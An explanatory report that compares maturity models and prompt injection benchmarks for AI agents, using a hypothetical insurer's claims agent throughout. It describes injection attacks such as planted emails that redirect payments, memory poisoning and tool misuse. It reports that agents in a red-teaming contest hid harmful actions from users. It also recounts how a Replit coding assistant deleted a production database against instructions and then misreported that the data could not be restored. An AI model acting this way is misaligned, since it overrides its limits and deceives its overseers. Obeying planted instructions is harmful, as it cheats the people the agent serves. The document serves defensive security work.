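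The Alliance advises most organisations not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the step up from Level 4 is often steep and expensive and may reduce risk very little. Many enterprises should aim for Level 3 or 4 in the foundational and structural categories, and for Level 4 or 5 only where their use of AI requires it. Smaller organisations, or those new to AI, may start with Level 2 or 3. The insurer might choose Level 4 for application security and security monitoring, because its claims agent pays out money, and Level 3 for most other categories.

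Cycode observes that by the time a maturity model reaches a steering committee, this advice has usually been dropped and Level 5 has become the plan. Even a company that follows the advice is hard to judge from outside. A business partner who hears that the insurer is at Level 3 for incident response cannot tell whether it chose to stop there or tried for Level 4 and failed.

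## OWASP's grid of agent types and governance levels

OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model starts with the agent, whereas the SANS model and the AISMM start with the company. Its grid has the type of agent on one axis and how well the organisation can oversee it on the other. Each cell gives a verdict on that combination, the harshest being "do not deploy".

OWASP published the grid on 3 June 2026 in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a report first released in July 2025. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report and works for the security company Pillar Security, presented the grid at a conference the next day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he said most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them and still rely on oversight designed for office copilots.

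### Nine tiers and five levels

Published accounts give different sizes for the grid. A Cloud Security Alliance note lists nine agent tiers and five governance levels, which makes 45 cells, while Infosecurity Magazine lists six tiers and four levels. The larger count is better supported, because the magazine also says that the axes run up to federated systems and adaptive automated enforcement, but its lists include neither. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* includes the fifth governance level that the magazine omits.

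| Tier | Kind of agent | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| AT0: shadow AI | Tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval | A claims handler pastes medical reports into a personal chatbot account |
| AT1: vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls it fully and the company only uses it | The office assistant |
| AT2: platform-integrated | An AI platform that works on the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | A search tool for old claim files |
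| AT3: citizen developer agent | Someone sets up its steps and prompts without writing code, and it acts on real data | A manager's agent for sorting complaints |
| AT4: code-executing agent | It writes and runs code, with access to a computer or cloud account | The programmers' coding agent |
| AT5: custom in-house agent | The company built it and controls its identity, tools and limits | The claims agent |
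| The three tiers above AT5 | Systems of several agents, up to federated ones that cross organisations | The claims agent settles repair costs with a garage chain's agent |

The governance levels run from 0 to 4:

- Level 0, unaware and ad hoc: nobody recognises that agents carry risks of their own, and the company keeps few logs.
- Level 1, experimentation without guardrails: pilots run under a general AI policy, with an occasional attack test but no set limits on what an agent may decide.
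- Level 2, policy-defined with a human in the loop: a named person is responsible for agents, and people must approve high-impact decisions. The company keeps logs but only checks them periodically.
- Level 3, integrated and continuous oversight: dashboards track agents in real time, staff can pause an agent with a kill switch, and software enforces the company's policies.
- Level 4, adaptive governance: the company keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and regulations change.

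The tier definitions mix who built the agent with what it can do. An in-house agent that only sorts email into folders would be AT5, a tier above a coding agent that can delete a database. Two assessors could also reasonably disagree about the office assistant. The vendor controls it, which suggests AT1, but it works on the insurer's own email and documents, which suggests AT2.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

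The report classifies risks using the categories of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) released this list on 10 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), name a real incident for six of the ten categories.

| Category | What it could look like at the insurer | Incident named |
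|---|---|---|
| ASI01: agent goal hijack | A planted email changes what the claims agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02: tool misuse | The claims agent uses its payment tool, which it is allowed to use, to pay a fraudster | Amazon Q |
| ASI03: identity and privilege abuse | A leaked credential lets an agent reach systems outside its job | None |
| ASI04: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An add-on for reading repair invoices starts copying them to a stranger | GitHub MCP exploit |
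| ASI05: unexpected code execution | A text file leads the coding agent to run an attacker's command | AutoGPT |
| ASI06: memory and context poisoning | The claims agent remembers a false note that a garage is pre-approved | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07: insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the office assistant reports that a claim has passed its checks | None |
| ASI08: cascading failures | One wrong fraud alert makes other automated systems freeze hundreds of payments | None |
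| ASI09: human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a clerk to release a bad payment | None |
| ASI10: rogue agents | An agent acts on its own and hides what it did | Replit |

In the last incident, which involved no attacker, a coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports OWASP's conclusion that preventing accidents and preventing attacks is largely the same job, because an attacker could have used the same permissions through prompt injection.

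This conflicts with Cochran's advice to give injected payments to the security team and invented policy clauses to the legal or risk department. Fogel wants the teams to share their monitoring data and incident plans so that they don't misdiagnose an incident while it is happening. His approach seems better for the first hour, when the insurer has to stop the claims agent but knows only that it is making wrong payments. Cochran's division becomes useful once the insurer knows the cause.

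The evidence for the ten risks was uneven in December 2025, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks "are not theoretical". Four categories had no incident, including ASI07 and ASI08, the two most specific to multi-agent systems and so to the grid's highest tiers. The evidence had improved by June, and Help Net Security reports that the new edition ties nearly every category to known vulnerabilities, vendor warnings or breaches.

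The categories also overlap. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of them, and the Cloud Security Alliance argues that five depend mainly on what an agent's identity lets it access. A single planted email could hijack the claims agent's goal and cause the agent to misuse its payment tool and mislead a clerk, so a company that has dealt with eight of the ten categories has not removed 80% of its risk.

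The Alliance goes too far when it says that an agent's identity entirely limits the damage from a hijacked goal. A claims agent that has been hijacked but has no access to the payment system could still persuade a clerk to make a payment.

The Top 10 has no levels, so it works better as a vocabulary than as a maturity model. Trent (2026) notes in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that security teams still have to turn it into controls, warning signs and checkpoints. The Top 10 also helps people compare documents. For example, OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a mapping between the Top 10 and the requirements of AIUC-1.

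### Three agents and two remedies

Suppose the insurer is at Level 1. It has a general AI policy and once paid testers to attack the claims agent, but it has never decided what its agents may do without approval.

Fogel showed the grid in three colours. In a green cell, governance matches the agent. In a yellow cell, the security and governance teams may not see everything the agent does. In a red cell, the company is running the agent without the governance it needs. Fogel's advice was "Don't operate in the red cells". A company in a red cell can either add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. The colours below are illustrative.

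| Agent | Tier | Colour at Level 1 | Raise governance | Cut autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | AT1 | Yellow | Name an owner and review the vendor's logs | Keep it out of folders with customer data |
| Coding agent | AT4 | Red | Monitor its commands live, with a way to stop it | Let it suggest code but not run it |
| Claims agent | AT5 | Red | Monitor payments live, with a kill switch | Have a clerk release each payment |

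Moving to a higher governance level is slow and may be expensive. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the report calls for stronger versions of ordinary security measures, along with a live record of each agent's normal behaviour, real-time containment and credentials that expire quickly. Zenity's *AMA Webinar* shows that several of the report's authors work for security vendors, which have an interest in selling such tools, but the report also offers a remedy that may not require buying anything.

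Cutting an agent's autonomy may not change its type on the grid. The coding agent drops out of AT4 if it can no longer run code. But if a clerk has to release the claims agent's payments, that agent stays at AT5 because the insurer still built it, even though it is now much less dangerous. The clerk's approval meets one requirement of Level 2, so the insurer might get credit on the governance axis for a change it made to the agent. According to VPN Central, the report's separate taxonomy distinguishes supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents, but autonomy is not an axis of the grid.

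*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) avoids this by setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. The matrix is for agents that do security work, but the approach is easy to apply to other agents. The insurer could let the claims agent read email and check policies on its own but require approval for payments. Each row also records who is accountable for the decision and when the permission expires. An expiry date would have ended the forgotten pilot's permissions in Borah's example.

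Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which appears in Help Net Security's account of the report, is a simpler test. Under this rule, an agent may have any two of three capabilities without human approval: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three needs a person in the loop. The claims agent reads customer files, opens strangers' emails and sends replies, so it needs a person in the loop even if it never makes a payment.

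Neither remedy is certain to work. A company might try to restrict its coding agent to commands on an approved list. But a vulnerability in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that a harmless approved command ran the attacker's code. Cursor ran the command without asking because it was on the list.

Human approval also becomes less careful as the number of requests grows. *Securing AI Agents Means Following Behavior, Not Boundaries*, by Geordie, a vendor that reviewed the report before publication, notes that people can't review an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. A clerk who releases 300 payments a day will soon approve most of them at a glance. The insurer might do better to send the clerk only large payments and payments to new accounts.

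### A list of mismatches, if the company knows its agents

The insurer ends up with three verdicts and no overall score. This is more useful to it than a single stage, because the list shows where to start, but less useful to an outsider comparing companies. Counting red cells can mislead, because a company that searches harder finds more agents and probably more red cells. An insurer with six red cells among 40 known agents might be safer than one with a single red cell among the three agents it has noticed.

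The grid therefore depends on an agent inventory, which most firms lack. According to IBM data cited in the report and covered by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI.

AT0 is an odd tier because it depends on whether the company knows about an agent, rather than on what the agent does. If a programmer installs a second coding agent without telling anyone, it can do everything an AT4 agent can, but it counts as AT0, at the bottom of the axis. Until somebody finds it, the insurer can't apply either of the two remedies, monitoring or restriction. The insurer can then approve it and move it to AT4, or block it. Blocking may only send the programmer to a personal laptop, as in the "Framework of No" that SANS describes. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, made a similar point at the launch when he called "people hiding and not doing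 AI" a vulnerability.

He also advised companies to find their most advanced agents and deal with the riskiest first, but these may not be the same agents. EchoLeak affected an office assistant that would probably be AT1, the lowest tier a company can knowingly choose. Help Net Security lists 57 security advisories for n8n, a workflow platform that would often be AT3, and 22 for Claude Code, a coding agent that would be AT4. Advisory counts are weak evidence of danger because popular projects attract more people looking for flaws, but these counts don't suggest that risk rises with tier.

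AT5 may also give a company too much confidence, since under its definition the builder controls the agent's tools and boundaries. In March 2026, an attacker placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a component that connects many agent frameworks to language models. People downloaded the compromised version nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. The insurer could have written all of the claims agent's own code and still installed that version.

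A placement can also go out of date quickly. OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, and seven of them released updates at least daily. If the office assistant's vendor lets it run code in next week's update, the insurer will have an AT4 agent without having decided to adopt one.

### Who checked the claim

Saleme objects in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* that the grid records what a company says it does, but not who verified it. For example, two companies that placed themselves at Level 3 would occupy the same cell, even if one relied on its own staff's word and the other had outsiders attack its agents and publish the results.

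He compares this with SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a company's controls. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed, while a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period of time. An insurer whose design documents include a kill switch has something like a Type I report. To get closer to a Type II report, someone would have to press the switch on several occasions and check whether payments stopped.

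Saleme overstates when he says that every earlier maturity model has the same flaw, since BSIMM uses outside assessors and SANS caps scores that have no supporting documents. But he is right about the grid. If the insurer wrongly believes it is at Level 3, the claims agent's cell may turn from red to green, and the insurer could follow the grid and still keep running an agent that it should have restricted.

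His remedy is a third axis for evidence, based on five classes from a test of payment systems for agents. They could apply to a rule that the claims agent may pay no more than $5,000:

| Class | Type of evidence | For the payment limit |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documents or inspection of the system at rest | The limit is in the settings |
| E2 | The system's response when a request arrives | It refuses a test payment of $6,000 |
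| E3 | What happens at settlement | No money leaves the account |
| E4 | Replayed attacks, and whether their effects persist | Testers repeat the attack and the limit still holds |
| E5 | Separation between contexts, with positive and negative controls | Nothing planted in one customer's claim changes the limit for another's |

Each class limits what a company may claim. If the payment system refuses a request for $6,000, the insurer can say that the system refused that request, but not that it enforces the limit, because two payments of $3,000 might both go through.

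These classes would make the grid more informative, but they don't answer Saleme's own question because they grade the type of test and not the tester. The insurer's programmers could produce E4 evidence about their own agent. Saleme answers that any reviewer with a test account can repeat the tests. That may work for a payment service that gives accounts to outsiders, but nobody outside the insurer can test its claims agent without permission. A useful third axis would have to record both how a control was tested and who tested it.

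OWASP does not seem to have replied to Saleme. The closest thing to an answer is a line in its report, which Geordie quotes: "Pre-deployment certification loses value the moment an agent begins". An agent gathers new context, loads new tools and may change its own settings, so an outside test from January may be a poor guide to the same agent in June. That is a good reason to repeat the test, but a company's own claim about its agent would go out of date in the same way.

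## AgentStripes and the MLCommons ladder, which grade a single agent

Naik and colleagues tie each AgentStripes level to one released version of an agent. If the insurer assesses version 12 of its claims agent and then releases version 13, the old level lapses. This partly addresses the problem OWASP raised, that an agent keeps changing after it is certified.

The Agentic Product Maturity Ladder from MLCommons also grades single agents, one task at a time. Its testers give an agent work to do and grade it on how often it does the right thing, whereas AgentStripes assessors mostly look for safeguards in the way an agent is built.

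### From evidence to stripes

AgentStripes has 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as tool design, human oversight and security. Most are simple statements that an assessor can check, for example that a run can't continue without limit. The assessor rates each one from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) for the agent as shipped. An approval step that customers have to switch on earns at most 1, as does a rule that exists only in the agent's written instructions.

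The assessor then grades the evidence separately from the rating. The last column below gives the highest level an agent can reach if the evidence in that row is the weakest it has for any of its main safety behaviours.

| Grade | Source of the evidence | Credit | For a rule that a clerk approves large payments | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | The manual describes the rule | 2 |
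| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | The code contains the approval step | 2 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | The insurer's traces show payments waiting for a clerk | 4 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | Outsiders can repeat the insurer's tests | 6 |
| E5a | The assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 | The assessor sends planted emails to a copy of the agent | 6 |
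| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 | A separate laboratory sends them | 7 |

There is also a grade E0, for capabilities the assessor could not assess.

One of the 40 capabilities is "Consequential actions controlled". It means that actions with real effects wait for a person's approval, or have limits that stop a mistake from doing serious harm. Suppose the claims agent's code sends every payment above $1,000 to a clerk. The assessment would go like this:

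1. Software scans the code for facts that limit the possible rating. Three language models, acting as judges, then read a selection of the agent's files. Each gives a rating and quotes the lines that support it.
2. Software checks that each quote really appears within three lines of the place the judge cited, and discards any that don't.
3. The judges give ratings of 2, 2 and 3, so the median, 2, becomes the rating.
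4. The quotes come from code, so the evidence is E2, with a credit of 0.70.
5. The capability earns a third of its rating times the evidence credit: 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.467.
6. The capability has high severity and therefore a weight of 3, so it adds 1.4 to the agent's total out of a possible 3.

The agent's score is the weighted average of these credits, multiplied by 100:

Score = 100 × Σ(weight × credit) ÷ Σ(weight)

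An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points, up to seven stripes. If the claims agent earned 0.467 on every capability, it would score 46.7 and receive three stripes.

Because the score multiplies the two numbers, a strong safeguard that appears only in the manual earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate safeguard that is in the code. The insurer could therefore score higher by describing a strong approval step than by building an adequate one. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that developers can raise their ratings by documenting mechanisms that don't exist, and they report the ratings and the evidence separately as well as combined.

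### The three gates

The gates limit how far a good score can carry an agent.

- The basics gate holds an agent at zero stripes if its purpose is undocumented, nobody else can run it, its tools have no descriptions, or its published code contains a live password or key.
- The safety gate holds it at one stripe if any of six safeguards is rated below 2. These are limits on runs, reporting of failures, protection of secrets, separation of untrusted input, control of consequential actions and, for agents that run code, isolation of that code.
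- The demonstration gate holds it at two stripes until someone has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs.

An agent's final level is the lowest of those set by its score and the three gates. Naik and colleagues give the example of an imaginary agent with the top rating on every established capability, all of it shown in code. The agent scores 71.4, enough for five stripes, but receives two because nobody has watched it run. To reach seven, it needs independent tests of every safety behaviour.

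For untrusted input, testers must try at least 20 planted instructions that the developer hasn't seen, and repeat each at least five times. The agent fails if any attempt triggers a consequential action. But an agent that obeys one planted email in a hundred would still pass the minimum 100 attempts about 37% of the time, if the attempts were independent. That failure rate might be acceptable for an agent that sorts photographs, but a fraudster can keep emailing the claims agent until an email works.

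The gates also miss some important weaknesses. Nine capabilities that the makers considered not yet common practice, including least privilege, count only when they raise the score. A claims agent's score would therefore not drop if it could read the whole customer table without needing to. No capability covers managing an agent's identity over time or securing messages between agents.

The safety gate was also too easy to pass on prompt injection. In the version Naik and colleagues tried, an agent could earn a 2 for passing outside text to the model as data, marked off from its instructions, even though the model may still obey commands in that text. The next version will give this at most a 1. To earn a 2, an agent that has read outside text must get approval for consequential actions or choose only from a list of actions fixed beforehand. The next version will also count least privilege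 normally.

### Thirty repositories, at most two stripes

Naik and colleagues applied AgentStripes to 30 public repositories of agents written in Python. Each had at least 500 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. The sample included coding agents, finished applications and frameworks that developers build on. The judges were Claude models, nearly all Sonnet 5.5.

The assessment used only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite rating, with nine at either zero or one stripe and three at either one or two.

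The undecided agents weren't necessarily worse. The judges could see at most 90,000 characters per agent, and they saw a median of 11 files, while the median agent had about 134. In 22 cases they couldn't rate a capability that one of the gates depends on, and each time the material they said they needed was in the repository but not in the selection they saw.

Among the ratings they could give, the most common safety shortfalls were in isolating code (16 agents) and controlling consequential actions (15 agents). Six of the seven frameworks failed the safety gate, three of them only because they ship with a safeguard turned off, such as the approval step in LangGraph. If the insurer built its claims agent on LangGraph, it would have to enable that step itself.

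The levels depended heavily on the gates' pass marks, which Naik and colleagues chose by their own judgement, without outside experts or data on harm. Lowering the safety gate's pass mark from 2 to 1 would change 13 of the 30 levels. By contrast, when they varied the weights, credits and similar settings in 2,000 random trials, no more than one level changed in any of them.

### Same agent, different files, different level

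When a new panel of judges rated the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.79. Naik and colleagues also compared two panels on 22 of the repositories, and for most of these the selection of files had changed. Only 11 levels matched, and kappa fell to 0.09.

The judges remained fairly consistent, giving the same rating 84% of the time where both panels rated a capability. But a different selection of files changed which capabilities they could rate, and one missing rating can change the result of a gate. In the most extreme example, a hypothetical agent has earned all seven stripes, but the assessor can't tell whether its runs have a limit, so its reported level drops to one, with a range of one to seven.

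Two careful assessors could therefore rate the claims agent differently because they had read different files. One might have the file that contains the approval step, while the other has the file that calls it. AgentStripes fairly reliably turns a fixed set of evidence into a level, but it does not yet reliably assess an agent. This should be fixable, and Naik and colleagues propose either always including the files that define each gate capability or letting the judges ask for more evidence.

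Disagreement about prompt injection may be harder to fix. When one judge found that an agent fell short on separating untrusted input, another judge agreed only 42% of the time, compared with 82% for control of consequential actions. An assessor can find an approval step by reading code, but it is much harder to tell from code whether a model will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

All the judges also came from one model family, so they may share blind spots. No human rated the agents for comparison. Software confirmed that 99% of the first panel's quotes existed, but nobody has checked whether the quotes support the ratings.

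These data are still better than those for any rival model. Naik and colleagues found no other agent maturity model with reported figures on agreement among its own assessors.

### What the trial can't establish

Naik and colleagues revised their software three times after seeing results on these repositories, and then revised the rules, so the trial was not an independent test of the model. Under the earlier rules, 26 agents had one stripe and four had two. Most of the change in ratings came from a new rule about missing evidence. The new rule accounts more honestly for what the judges couldn't see, but Naik and colleagues should now test it, as they plan to, on agents they didn't use to design it.

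AgentStripes also proposes a study to test whether more stripes mean fewer failures, which nobody has yet shown. One hypothesis is that, under attack, agents that fail the safety gate will have a violation rate at least ten percentage points higher than agents with similar scores that pass it. If they don't, the gate is probably measuring the wrong things.

All five authors work at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru. They declare no competing interests, but they have also published Traccia, a governance platform for AI systems, and AgentStripes rewards the kind of tracing such platforms provide. They did publish the capability model, the judges' prompt and answers, and the scoring code, which makes their work easier to check.

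AgentStripes is meant for developers planning improvements, for reviewers deciding what to look at first, and for research. It rules out using a level to certify or rank agents, or to approve one for deployment. A business partner that demanded three stripes from the insurer would go against that advice.

### The rungs of the MLCommons ladder

The ladder began in June 2025, when MLCommons asked its community what tests they would want to see before approving the launch of an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. It then announced that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would help develop an open standard for evaluating agents' reliability.

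McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting prototype in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*. An agent is graded separately for each task, so one that is good at booking flights gets no credit for managing investments. The last column gives their view of the available tests.

| Rung | What the agent must do | For the claims agent | State of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: Research grade | Do well on a research benchmark for the task | Passes an academic test of claims handling | Exist for some tasks |
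| R1: Capable | Be correct in usual circumstances | Pays simple claims correctly | Few designed to inform real decisions |
| R2: Bounded | Refuse work outside its task | Declines to give investment advice | Emerging |
| R3a: Confidential | Protect private information | Doesn't tell one customer about another's claim | No public ones for agents |
| R3b: Controlled | Consult the user and get consent for actions with serious effects | Asks before making an irreversible payment | None |
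| R3c: Robust | Cope with unusual cases, faults and ambiguity | Stops and reports when the payment system is down | Little or nothing |
| R4: Secure | Resist attacks and misuse | Ignores a planted instruction to pay a fraudster | Many for jailbreaks, none for every form of attack |
| R5: Reliable | Explain its actions, behave predictably and ignore irrelevant differences | Gives the true reason for refusing a claim | None for most of these |

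A jailbreak is a prompt that talks a model out of following its rules. Testers can work on the three R3 rungs in parallel.

MLCommons chose this order to save money, because there are thousands of tasks and a good benchmark for each would be very expensive. It plans to build an R1 benchmark for a task only once agents do well on existing research benchmarks, and to test agents on higher rungs only after they have passed the lower ones.

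Research benchmarks can't replace R1, because a developer may have trained an agent on them. MLCommons illustrates this with fictional agents that manage stock for small shops. InventoryAI scores 95% on the research benchmark but 54% on the R1 test, while BodegaBot, whose makers used real shop data, scores 98% and 90%.

### Security comes near the top

McGregor and colleagues put security at R4 because an agent that isn't bounded, confidential or robust usually can't be secure. Security tests can also reuse the earlier tests, since attackers often try to make an agent break one of its other requirements.

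This order is a sensible way to ration tests, but it doesn't suit a company deciding what to connect to its payment system. BodegaBot scores 23% on robustness, so it is "not eligible" for a security test. A shop owner may still buy it because it orders stock well, without knowing whether a supplier's email could redirect its orders. The insurer needs the claims agent's R4 result early, because an agent that obeys fraudsters shouldn't be able to pay anyone, while one that handles unusual claims badly can pass them to a clerk.

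R3b also leaves some doubt about what reaching a rung would prove. In another fictional example, agents negotiate car sales, and the dealership's management must approve every deal. McGregor and colleagues count all of these agents as controlled because of this requirement. It might work very well, but it depends on managers reading the deals, and a test of the agent wouldn't show whether they do.

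The top rung, R5, also covers more than safety. If a customer would accept either a basic or a premium ticket, an airline's R5 agent should book the premium one, because it serves the airline. An insurer and its policyholders could disagree about what this means for a claims agent.

So far the ladder is mostly a plan. In February 2026 MLCommons posted a revised file, still labelled V0.1 and dated December 2025, which changed the ladder's description from "a collection of benchmarks" to a "progressive evaluation framework". The new description is more accurate, because no benchmark above R0 existed. The prototype also doesn't set a numerical pass mark for any rung.

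The revision reports results for four tasks, none of them close to insurance claims: airline booking, retail orders, mobile phone support and running a vending machine. The first three tested whether an agent could succeed four times in a row, and no agent did so often enough to justify an R1 benchmark. The vending task might have been ready, but that needed more study. Models have improved a great deal since then, so some of these tasks may well qualify now, but in October 2026 Naik and colleagues still described the ladder as a prototype.

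### The claims agent under both schemes

Suppose the claims agent's code contains an approval step for payments, but a setting turns it off in production. An AgentStripes assessor who reads only the code could give the agent two stripes. A tester applying the MLCommons ladder with the production settings would probably see the agent pay a fraudster.

Suppose the approval step works and the agent resists every planted email, but a programmer has left the payment system's password in the code. A tester who only sends emails to the agent might never discover this, and the agent could reach R4. AgentStripes scans the code for credentials, so it could find the password and hold the agent at zero stripes.

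The two schemes also suit different agents. The insurer owns the claims agent's code and could have it assessed with AgentStripes now, but the MLCommons ladder may never include a benchmark for claims. The insurer can't inspect the code of its office assistant, but MLCommons could test that product from outside and publish one result for everyone who uses it.

Their results could be combined, because tests count as the strongest evidence in AgentStripes. A good R4 benchmark could therefore help an agent pass the demonstration gate. Until someone builds one, the insurer would have to commission its own tests to get above two stripes.

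Neither scheme fully covers how a particular company has set up its agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes a document that does. The draft covers banking and insurance. Several of the group work with MLCommons, and Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

A Profile is a description of one deployed agent that tests can disprove. It covers how much the agent does on its own, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The insurer might state that its agent handles only motor claims, can't change anyone's permissions and never pays without a clerk's approval. Changing the agent's model or giving it a new power to act could void the Profile.

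The claim can have three levels of support. For an Asserted Profile, the insurer compiles its own documents and settings. For a Validated Profile, it tests the agent in its own environment. For a Verified Profile, a qualified outsider runs those tests. The level therefore shows both whether anyone tested the claim and who did, which Saleme's five classes of evidence don't.

Hsu and colleagues also handle the case of the clerk who approves 300 payments a day at a glance well. They classify an agent's autonomy from its approval logs, so if the clerk accepts everything within seconds, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Testers can also insert harmless but incorrect payments and count how many the clerk catches.

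To compare its agent with those of other companies, the insurer needs a separate test, in which an independent assessor runs the agent in a shared environment with hidden scenarios. The insurer would learn nothing more from this test about how the agent behaves in its own systems, and results from tests in those systems cannot be compared with competitors' results. Hsu and colleagues say the shared test still needs more research, including on what exactly it should contain.

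The Profile also does not cover whether an agent's cybersecurity is adequate. A Verified Profile might show that the claims agent keeps to its payment limit in ordinary work, but not that it does so when a fraudster writes to it.

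## Benchmarks that attack agents

Testing how the claims agent responds to a fraudster requires sending it a fraudster's emails. Prompt injection benchmarks do this kind of testing, and they come closer than any maturity model to a shared measure of agent security. But accurate results can differ widely between benchmarks. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.5% on one test and 63% on another.

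### How AgentDojo works

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it, the benchmark puts an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office with email and files, a bank, a travel booking system or a team chat. Each test combines a user task with an injection task. The user task is ordinary work, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's instructions appear where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email.

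When the agent has finished, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. No person or language model has to judge the agent's answer, which removes one source of disagreement between testers.

An insurance version might ask the claims agent to pay a garage's repair bill, and plant an instruction in the garage's email to send $900 to a second account. There are four possible outcomes:

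| | Second account gets nothing | Second account gets $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Garage gets its money | Useful and safe | Useful but hijacked |
| Garage gets nothing | Safe but no use | Hijacked and no use |

AgentDojo scores useful work and attack success separately because either score alone can mislead. An agent that never pays anyone has an attack success rate of zero, but it also leaves the garages unpaid. If an agent pays both the garage and the attacker, a manager who only checks that garages get their money will miss the attack.

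AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as a direct user request. If the agent can't complete the task in that case, its failure to complete it during an attack isn't evidence of good defences.

*AgentDojo* (2024) presented the benchmark's first version, with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and described its attacks as "relatively simple". Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to tell them apart.

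Newer benchmarks use longer and more realistic tasks. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safeguard for agents, includes instructions from third parties that the agent ought to follow. The claims agent receives such instructions every day. For example, a garage may reasonably ask it to quote an invoice number with the payment. A defence that ignored every instruction in the email would stop the fraudster, but it would also make the agent ignore the garage's legitimate request.

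PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security vendor, PromptArmor benefits from finding weaknesses, but one genuine success is enough to show that a model can fail.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date, so some testers hold contests in which people invent new ones. The security company Gray Swan ran a large one in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI developers and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks,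 of which 8,648 succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Attackers succeeded against Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted, and against Opus in 13. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attacks succeeded against every model, and that more capable models weren't consistently more robust. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science exam, but Kimi's attack success rate was 4.8%, compared with 8.5% for Gemini.

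In most of the scenarios behind these percentages, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid it in only about half of those. If the claims agent paid a fraudster and then listed the payment in its report, the contest would usually record a failed attack. Concealment matters because a clerk who reads the report might still stop the payment, but the insurer would also want to know how often the agent carried out the harmful action, hidden or not.

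Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because contestants could see the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real fraudsters rarely know that much. But each rate is an average over every attempt, including those by beginners, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than average. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

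The attackers also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate as attempts accumulated, with little sign that they were running out of ideas.

Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan plans to use new scenarios and current models in each round. This keeps the contest relevant but makes rounds hard to compare, because a lower attack success rate could mean better models or harder scenarios. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents running within their production software. This should give a better idea of how finished products perform than testing a model alone.

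### What developers published in 2026

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. These results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

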